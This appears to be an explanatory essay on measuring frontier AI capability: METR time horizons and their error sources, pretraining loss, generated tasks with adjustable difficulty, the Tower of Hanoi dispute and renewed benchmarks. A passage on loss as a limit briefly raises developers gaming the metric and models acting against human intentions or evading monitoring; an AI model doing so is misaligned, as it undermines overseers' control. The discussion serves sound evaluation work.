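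The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long an AI agent spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent may always succeed on some and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

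METR's main method gives each model its own slope, so model rankings can depend on the chosen success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours, while one with a 50% horizon of 6 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 2.3 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that using the same slope for all models predicted held-out results better on 11 of their 12 measures, so some of the differences between slopes are probably noise.

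How long these tasks take people predicts whether models succeed at them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that models at the time solved almost all tasks that took people less than 4 minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took more than about 4 hours.

### Timing the humans

METR gets the human times by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages them on a logarithmic scale. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's human time is two hours.

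METR recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer 2 hours, because people who know the project well would often be faster.

A long task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't add up to a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR is more interested in work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

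In Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), a version of the suite, experts estimated the human times for 29% of the 228 tasks because METR had no valid measurements. Estimates were much more common among the long tasks, where only 5 of 31 had measured human times, according to METR (2026). The anchor is therefore weakest for the long tasks, which matter most for frontier models.

### How the time scale reached its own ceiling

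METR's February 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite was nearly saturated and had far fewer very long tasks than short ones. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, so the interval for Opus 4.6 only just excluded the possibility of no improvement. A task-by-task comparison could have been more precise.

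METR needs many long tasks because each one provides little information. With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives a task at a model's horizon 0.6² × 0.25, or 0.09, units of information. Reducing the standard error to half a doubling takes about 44 such tasks, even if their human times are exactly right. About 62 tasks two doublings below the horizon would give the same precision. Precision therefore declines gradually as a model's horizon passes the longest tasks, but METR had only 31 long tasks.

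If one model had a 64-hour horizon and another had a 128-hour horizon, the formula would predict success rates of 66% and 78% on 30-hour tasks, which are about as long as the suite's tasks get. Even if all 31 long tasks took 30 hours, the better model would solve only about four more of them.

Running each task several times adds little information, because a model usually gets the same result each time. METR normally runs each task six times, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that the standard fit predicts.

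On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. An outside anchor set each task's difficulty, but the test still had too few difficult tasks.

### Longer tasks

METR had already added longer tasks to the suite once because, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people 8 hours or less. For TH1.1, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models in the original analysis, and most of the new values were within the old confidence intervals.

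METR couldn't easily rerun some of the other 19 models because they were no longer public or needed major changes to the surrounding software. Measuring difficulty in human time keeps the units the same when the tasks change, but evaluators still need to rerun old models to check that the old and new tasks give consistent results. METR also found that the estimated trend depended on the mix of tasks.

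In November 2026, METR introduced a longer suite, TH2, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work.

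Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal estimates that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with roughly every four months on the original graph. This is a tenfold increase per year instead of an eightfold one.

Timing people on such tasks takes a lot of expert time. TH1.1 typically had about four human attempts per task. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of expert work, and 50 such tasks would take about four working years. Estimating the times takes much less work, but estimation errors that affect only the long tasks can change the growth rate as well as the horizons.

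Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 64 hours in two years. That is six doublings, or one every four months. If the longest tasks take people half as long as the experts estimated, the final horizon is 32 hours and the doubling time is 4.8 months. This error of 0.8 months would be larger than the reported change from four months to 3.6.

### Whether each doubling is an equal step

The standard formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with results from 26 AI models on the 228 TH1.1 tasks. They replaced the straight line between log human time and AI difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve that could rise at different rates but never fall. All the models shared the same curve.

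The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for AI. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

If the curve were only a tenth as steep in the flat stretch as elsewhere, going from 2 to 30 minutes, which is 3.9 doublings of the horizon, would take no more improvement in ability than 0.4 doublings elsewhere. That is the same improvement as going from 8 hours to about 10.5.

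The researchers checked whether the spline predicted results on new tasks better than the straight line. They divided the tasks into 79 families of related tasks, hid about a fifth of the families at a time and predicted the hidden results from the rest. Two versions of the new method did better than the shared-slope formula on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the evidence for most individual models was inconclusive.

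The old and new methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the flat stretch does not account for recent long horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's graph. Their criticism mainly affects how to interpret progress around the time of GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes.

They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and the match was closer than for their own corrected horizons. METR's graph may therefore show relative ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong. That supports using the graph to follow the trend, but not to claim that a model with a 10-minute horizon can do half of all 10-minute tasks.

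In a suite of longer tasks, difficulty for AI could also rise unevenly with task length. If tasks of one and two working weeks turn out to be equally hard for AI, a small improvement will look like a doubling of the task length a model can handle. Evaluators can check this only after several models have attempted the new tasks with mixed success.

Human time is also a poor anchor for some kinds of work. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and another group found it to be a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers measuring robots, for example, may need a different anchor.

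### Errors in the human times

METR's standard analysis treats each human completion time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, instead allowed for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and guessed times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
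|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon. Correcting the mistake moves the whole line up on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope.

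The average time includes only people who finished. Some of those who gave up would have needed much longer, so leaving them out makes a task look shorter than it is. Using contractors makes it look longer, because they don't know the project and work more slowly than experienced staff. These biases may not cancel out, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than claims about exactly how many hours of human work a model can do.

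The trend could be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. The long tasks would then take an ordinary expert longer than the data suggest, so the true horizons of recent models would be longer and horizons would have grown faster. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

A model with a long horizon on METR's tasks may do much worse in an office. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

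The benchmark time horizons in this comparison come from converting Epoch index scores, not from testing the models on METR's tasks. The conversion could therefore account for part of the gap, especially since it extends to task lengths where METR had few measurements. Naam's figures are good evidence against treating those extrapolations as forecasts of real work, but weaker evidence that METR's own measurements are wrong.

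METR itself gives several reasons to expect a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. In its studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. (Its newest evaluations also include work that depends on judgement.)

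A constant gap would matter less than a growing one. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work might follow the benchmark trend about 20 months later. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If this continues, the benchmark will overstate the speed of progress as well as its level. Four months is too short to establish whether the gap is growing.

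### Reasoning tokens and rated demands

Test designers can anchor difficulty to the length of a model's reasoning as well as to human time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning first. It reports one horizon in human time and another in reasoning tokens, the word fragments that the model o3-mini produces while working on a question. GPT-5.5's horizons were about 3 minutes and about 1,500 tokens.

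The two anchors give similar growth rates. The human-time horizon doubled every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691), and the token horizon every 437 days (341 to 571). The token interval is narrower, but it leaves out uncertainty in the token counts, whereas the human-time interval includes uncertainty in the human times. Token counts are easier to collect than human times, but they measure only how hard a question is for o3-mini, so they are a less useful guide for questions far beyond that model's ability.

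*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which rates what a test item requires rather than how long it takes. Its 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge in several areas, and features such as how unusual or easy to guess the item is. Each scale runs from 0 upwards, with written descriptions of levels up to 5 that a language model applies to every item.

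A chemistry question might need a lot of specialist knowledge but little reasoning, while a logic puzzle might need the reverse. Evaluators can estimate a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The resulting profile can show that two models with similar overall scores have different strengths.

Because the ratings come from the item's content, they also apply to items that no AI model has answered. The researchers trained a program to predict a model's success from these ratings, and it did better than predictors that worked directly from the text, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. This result is more useful evidence than a good fit to old answers, because a lasting test must keep adding new items.

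But the ratings depend on how well the judge understands the task. A language model may be able to identify a question that needs advanced mathematics but be unable to tell which of two research problems is harder. Tasks at the top level of a scale can also differ greatly in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's test would be useful here too, because two neighbouring levels of demand might be almost equally hard for AI.

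### Pretraining loss

Developers can avoid tasks altogether and measure how well a model predicts text. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Later they go through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward them for good answers and successful work. Pretraining loss measures only the result of the first stage:

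Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

The sum runs over all N tokens in a text that developers keep out of the training data. This average is also called log-perplexity. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its average loss is 0.80. If a better model raises the last probability to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.67.

A language model's loss falls when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct next token, even if it would still usually guess that token wrong. Every token contributes a graded score that can improve a little at a time, so loss has no item ceiling of the kind that affects exams. But loss does have a floor, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor, and researchers do not know exactly where that floor is.

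OpenAI published a record of its models' loss in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that improvement in predicting text is central to progress in AI and that developers should use it as a shared basis for safety standards. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematical results.

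*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the 13 models in the record, all of which OpenAI had measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Nobody has shown that equal falls in loss are equal gains in capability, so this doesn't mean that capability grew seven times as fast.

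The measurement also has technical problems. Different models may divide text into different tokens, which changes the average loss per token. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also notes that the sample was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the graph's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, though the post expresses doubt about this.

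A larger problem is that the loss record doesn't reflect most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI released the two models almost three years apart, and their losses were similar, but GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on the Epoch index. Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and the shift to reasoning models.

Kaplan responded for Anthropic in December with the company's own loss curve and a series of examples in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The table gives the values from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary.

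| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss, about five weeks of progress at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

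These examples are strong evidence that loss is not enough on its own to measure finished models. But Kaplan still calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss could also help explain a jump in capability. If scores rise while loss stays the same, the cause is more likely to be reinforcement learning or better use of the model than better pretraining.

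Using loss as a limit creates further problems. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also adjust their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. Kaplan therefore wants developers to also track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

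Loss values from different companies aren't comparable either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Measuring loss on a shared text, per character instead of per token, would remove much of this difference. But if the text became public, later models might train on it.

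## Procedurally generated tasks with adjustable difficulty

In procedural generation, a program writes new test items on demand. It draws fresh numbers or rules for each item, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised the exact answer. Most generators also have difficulty settings, such as the number of steps in a proof. When models start to get everything right, evaluators can raise the difficulty instead of replacing the test.

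Adjusting the difficulty of generated tasks works only if the settings control difficulty for AI models and harder items require more of the ability the test is meant to measure, and either condition can fail.

### Item generation for human tests

Researchers in educational testing have worked on automatic item generation since the 1980s. The simplest method turns a proven item into a template and replaces details such as names and numbers. In *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty*, Sun, Liu and Luo (2019) note two weaknesses of this method: items from one template can differ in difficulty, and people can learn the template through practice.

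The psychologist Susan Embretson started instead from the mental steps that a problem requires. Designers identify the features that add to the mental work, vary them deliberately and use them to predict how hard each item will be. The linear logistic test model expresses this as a formula. It keeps Rasch's item curve but replaces each item's separately estimated difficulty with a weighted sum:

*b*ᵢ = *d* + Σ ηₘ*q*ᵢₘ

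Here *q*ᵢₘ is usually 1 if item *i* has feature *m* and 0 if it does not, ηₘ is the difficulty the feature adds, and *d* is a constant. Analysts estimate the weights ηₘ from people's answers to some items, then add them up to predict the difficulty of items nobody has taken.

Sun and colleagues built a generator for number series because existing tests had ceiling effects among Chinese students. The easiest series add the same whole number each time, as in 3, 6, 9, 12, 15. In a harder one, such as 3, 4, 6, 9, 14, each gap between numbers, from the third on, is the sum of the two gaps before it. Having to work out the gaps adds 3.81 to the difficulty, and the rule for the gaps adds 1.77, for a total of 5.58.

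Features can also interact. Fractions add 3.15 to a series' difficulty and multiplying by a constant adds 0.98, but a series with both is only 2.35 harder than the easiest kind, because people can multiply fractions without finding a common denominator. The formula includes an extra term of −1.78 to account for this.

The researchers gave 92 items to 466 students and dropped seven from the analysis. The features explained 77% of the variance in difficulty among the remaining 85. This is a strong result, but the features' weights were estimated from the same answers, so predictions for new items would probably be less accurate. Some items were also predicted in the wrong order of difficulty. Whole-number series whose gaps grow by a constant factor were predicted to be 0.45 units harder than certain series of square roots, but they were 0.72 units easier.

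*Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (Loe, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar generator based on five mental operations, such as noticing that two series alternate. All five helped predict difficulty.

Generated items still need checking. One of the dropped items, 2, 5, 7, 12, 19, was meant to require two steps, but each number from the third on is just the sum of the previous two. In another example from the study, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, the generator's rule gives 19 as the next number, but these are also the first five primes, so 13 is just as defensible.

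### How an AI task generator works

*RLVE* (2025) describes a generator as a combination of a text template, a program that produces problems, and a program that checks answers. To create an item, the evaluator picks a difficulty level and a seed, which is a number that fixes the program's random choices. For a sorting task, a higher level might produce a longer list. The generator inserts the list into the template, the model answers, and the checker marks the answer. The same seed and settings always produce the same item.

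Generators can keep scores comparable while resisting contamination. Evaluators can test next year's models on new items made with this year's settings. The two sets will have the same average difficulty, apart from random variation, so evaluators don't need to reuse any items to link the scores.

The earlier projects DyVal and GSM-Symbolic made this approach well known in AI research. DyVal, from 2024, generated test sets at several levels of difficulty. GSM-Symbolic turned school word problems from GSM8K into templates with replaceable names and numbers.

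Newer generators cover many more kinds of task. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library of more than 100 generators for subjects such as algebra, logic and games. Some settings change the difficulty, such as the number of points in a graph, while others change only the style, such as the names of variables. *Reasoning Core* (2026) combines several settings into one continuous difficulty setting. If a value corresponds to 3.4 proof steps, the program can choose three steps 60% of the time and four steps 40%.

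*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) generates problems in defeasible reasoning, in which new evidence can overturn an earlier conclusion. It has 12 tasks and 15 levels. For each item, the program writes a set of premises, rules and conflicts, and a logic engine works out which claims hold. The program rejects any item that lacks the structure the task requires.

Every score depends on that engine, so a bug could affect thousands of items. Deveci and colleagues checked it against an independently written engine on 11,400 sets of rules, and the two engines' results matched on whether each claim held. Few makers of hand-written benchmarks check their answer keys so thoroughly.

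### Similar items with very different results

Two items from the same template can look equally hard to a person but give very different results for a model. GSM-Symbolic found that models' scores varied when only the names and numbers in a problem changed.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found a more extreme case of sensitivity to wording in CLADDER, a generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They asked GPT-5.2 two questions 100 times each. The questions were nearly identical apart from their variable names, but the model got the first right every time and the second only 8% of the time. When they deleted "hard" from "hard-working" in the first question, accuracy fell to about 0%.

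As with METR's tasks, evaluators therefore learn much less from repeated attempts at one item than from single attempts at many different items. They should also give every model in a comparison the same generated items, so that no model gets an easier set by luck.

Clarke and colleagues also found shortcuts in CLADDER's questions. Many ask whether an action makes an outcome more likely. A model can nearly always answer these by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, used such surface features to answer 87% of all questions correctly.

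Removing the background conditions and the description of the causal structure from CLADDER's questions lowered the accuracy of five leading language models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even without the numbers needed to calculate the answer, models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned CLADDER's patterns from published examples.

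The deletions show that a model can score well on CLADDER without reasoning about causes. They don't prove that the models can't reason about causes, because a competent person would also make a sensible guess from an incomplete question. Clarke and colleagues recommend comparing language models with a simpler model trained on the generator's public data. This comparison would help reveal the same weakness in other generators.

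### Whether higher settings are harder for models

Raising the difficulty settings usually lowers scores. When Stojanovski and colleagues switched Reasoning Gym from easy to hard settings, o3-mini's accuracy fell by 72 points on code tasks and 34 on graph tasks. The size of the drop can also differ between models. On geometry tasks, o3-mini lost 33 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 12.

ArgGYM's results show a similar pattern. The table gives the share of tasks that four models completed at low and high levels. The last column gives each drop in logits, the log-odds units used for linking benchmarks.

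| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.1% | 76.5% | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5% | 35.0% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.8% | 26.2% | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.2% | 16.0% | 1.5 |

The higher levels are harder for all four models. They also separate DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from Qwen3.5-27B, which are practically tied at the lower levels. A single difficulty scale in Rasch's sense would require every model to lose about the same number of logits from the lower levels to the higher ones, but GPT-OSS-120B lost nearly twice as many as Gemini 3.8 Flash. It would therefore be wrong to say that level 12 is one unit harder than level 4 for every model.

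One setting determines whether an argument's strength depends on its weakest link or its last one, and the effect of this setting can reverse from task to task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better overall with the last-link rule (51% to 39%), but it did much better with the weakest-link rule when the task was to find where an argument fails (73% to 28%).

Deveci and colleagues don't claim that the levels are calibrated for difficulty. Each level changes several features at once, and after controlling for those features, they found no detectable effect of level on 11 of the 12 tasks. This suggests that evaluators could apply the linear logistic test model to AI by estimating how much each feature adds to difficulty and using the estimates to predict the difficulty of new combinations. They would need to check those predictions on several unrelated AI model families.

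### Predicting difficulty from a question's text

Many questions don't come from a program with settings that control difficulty, but evaluators can try to predict how hard they are from their text. Truong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and measured difficulty for school reading questions, so the predictions explained about 59% of the variance in measured difficulty. They consider the method untested for multi-step reasoning, open-ended writing and interactive tasks.

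In an earlier paper, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), the group used difficulty prediction to create new questions. One model learns to predict difficulty from a question's text, so evaluators don't have to test every new question on many AI systems. A second model writes questions for a requested difficulty. A search step can then look for questions with a predicted difficulty close to the target.

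This could supply the hard items that adaptive tests run out of. But the search relies on predicted difficulty, so it may select questions that are easier than predicted. The risk is greatest at difficulties above the range of the training data, where evaluators most need new items. The paper acknowledges that poor predictions can produce questions with the wrong difficulty or content, and it recommends human review.

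### Why a larger puzzle need not require more ability

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The same method works for any number of disks. The player moves all but the largest disk to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the others on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work without requiring a new idea.

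Suppose a model knows the method and makes each move correctly with probability *p*. If a single mistake makes the answer wrong, the model's chance of success is *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. The table also shows the length of the answer, assuming about 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% | Success at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
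| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | below 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | below 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right usually solves the puzzle with 8 disks and almost always fails with 12, although its ability to work out each move is the same. Adding disks therefore tests the model's error rate and how long an answer it can produce. Halving the error rate lets the model handle about one more disk.

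In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine adjustable puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain puzzle size. The researchers had expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to collapse abruptly. But a small constant error rate also produces an abrupt collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, so the shape of the decline can't show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

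Reliability over many steps is still worth measuring. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) used a simple task to measure how many steps models could carry out in one response. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The 18-fold difference between GPT-5 and Gemini would be only about four disks on the Tower of Hanoi, so the number of steps is easier to interpret than puzzle size.

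### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi became the centre of a public argument in June 2025, when Apple researchers used it and three other puzzles to test reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). In Checker Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

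Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size on every puzzle. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. On the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, including the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills for planning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment, partly because long answers could exceed the output limit. Apple allowed 64,000 tokens, which is enough to write out the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short, and the automatic marking counted this as a failure.

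The token limit can't explain failures with 8 disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens for the final answer. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests the models stopped too early. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that with 8 disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. A choice to keep the answer short wouldn't explain such errors.

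A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain these failures either. If half of all attempts went wrong by move 40, the same rate would spoil about 42% of attempts at the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle nearly every time. Its error rate per move therefore seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle, which supports Apple's view that the failures involved more than occasional slips.

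Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original study counted failures on these impossible versions. Shojaee and colleagues removed those versions and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so each answer was short. The model still began to struggle at about 8 disks. They made only 10 attempts at each size, but the result is good evidence that output length wasn't the whole problem.

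On solvable versions of River Crossing, the same model reliably handled 100 pairs when the boat had four seats. The hardest versions had four or five pairs but only three seats, which leaves far fewer ways to cross safely. Using the number of pairs as the difficulty setting would therefore put these puzzles in the wrong order.

Later studies changed their designs in response to the criticism. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and stopped at 8 disks to avoid the output limit. *LEAD* (2026) gave the model the best strategy and had it report the new position after every move, to distinguish wrong choices of move from errors in tracking the pieces.

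Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a puzzle of more than a million moves. Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate model call, so the model never has to deal with a long history. It also asks for each move repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move is

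1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If each vote is 99% accurate and an answer must lead by three votes to win, the chance of solving a 20-disk puzzle is about 34%. Requiring a lead of four raises the chance to about 99%. These figures assume that errors are independent. To reduce shared errors, MAKER therefore also discards responses that show signs of trouble, such as the wrong format. Relatively small models without special reasoning training were good enough.

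The collapse Apple found was therefore real for those models working alone, but it didn't show a general limit on what AI systems can do. The exact collapse points are also out of date, because even the newest models tested in these puzzle studies, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, are now well behind the frontier.

### When one program solves every item

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the test included few attempts. The full solution has 32,767 moves, but the same short program works for any number of disks. When models may write code, the number of disks therefore hardly affects difficulty, and puzzles of every size are effectively one test item.

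Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on code by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The solutions to these puzzles are well known, so a model might write a correct program from memory. The ban makes sense for studying how a model reasons unaided, but less so for predicting what people can do with AI, because many systems can write and run code.

The problem affects many other generators. If a generator calculates its answer key with an efficient program, a model that can write the same program can solve every item.

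Test designers could choose problems that are much easier to create than to solve. For example, a generator can multiply two large primes, and the model then has to factor the product. But with large enough primes, this would mainly test computing power or require a mathematical breakthrough. A more promising option is to change the rules from item to item, so that the model has to understand each new problem before it can write a program to solve it. Evaluators would then have to show that the sets of rules are about equally hard.

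### Which abilities generators can test

Generators work best where formal rules determine the answer, as in arithmetic, logic and planning puzzles. Much professional work requires creativity, extensive knowledge and answers without a fixed structure, and Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that generators are poorly suited to tasks that require any of these.

Even within reasoning, results from one family of generated tasks may not carry over to a similar test. Deveci and colleagues compared ArgGYM with other tests of defeasible reasoning, using 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The rank correlation was 0.82 with one test, 0.70 with another and −0.38 with a third. Twelve combinations are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the differences between them are a reason not to treat ArgGYM as a measure of defeasible reasoning in general.

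ArgGYM separated the models better than LogicBench, an existing benchmark of logical reasoning. The same 12 combinations scored between 81.7% and 85.5% on LogicBench and between 1.3% and 39.3% on ArgGYM.

Clarke and colleagues found an even larger mismatch. Frontier models scored 29 to 44 points lower on CounterBench, a separately written test of causal reasoning, than on CLADDER. Their CounterBench scores were close to chance, while the simple classifier trained on CLADDER's surface features got 79%. Such capable models probably have some relevant ability, so CounterBench's wording or marking may partly explain their low scores.

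A generator can supply endless new puzzles about invented facts, but it can't produce a new medical finding or a bug that programmers ran into. To test models on such material, evaluators have to keep collecting real examples.

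## Test sets that are renewed

Evaluators can renew a benchmark by collecting new real examples as they appear. Programming contests take place every week, programmers keep finding new bugs, and events settle questions that nobody could have answered a month earlier. Models are unlikely to have seen these items in training, because most didn't exist when developers collected the training data.

Renewal protects less reliably against a ceiling, because a new item isn't necessarily harder than the one it replaces. Renewal also makes scores from different dates harder to compare.

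### Problems with a date on them

LiveCodeBench tests how well models write and repair computer programs. According to LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench v6*, the benchmark continuously collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one came out. Evaluators can then limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends. Contest organisers write the problems, and a program can check most solutions by running them.

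The date filter reduces the number of usable problems. If a model solves 80% of 500 problems, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. If only 50 of those problems are recent enough and the model still solves 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points. A fair comparison between models needs problems that are newer than all of them, so the most recent model determines which problems can be used.

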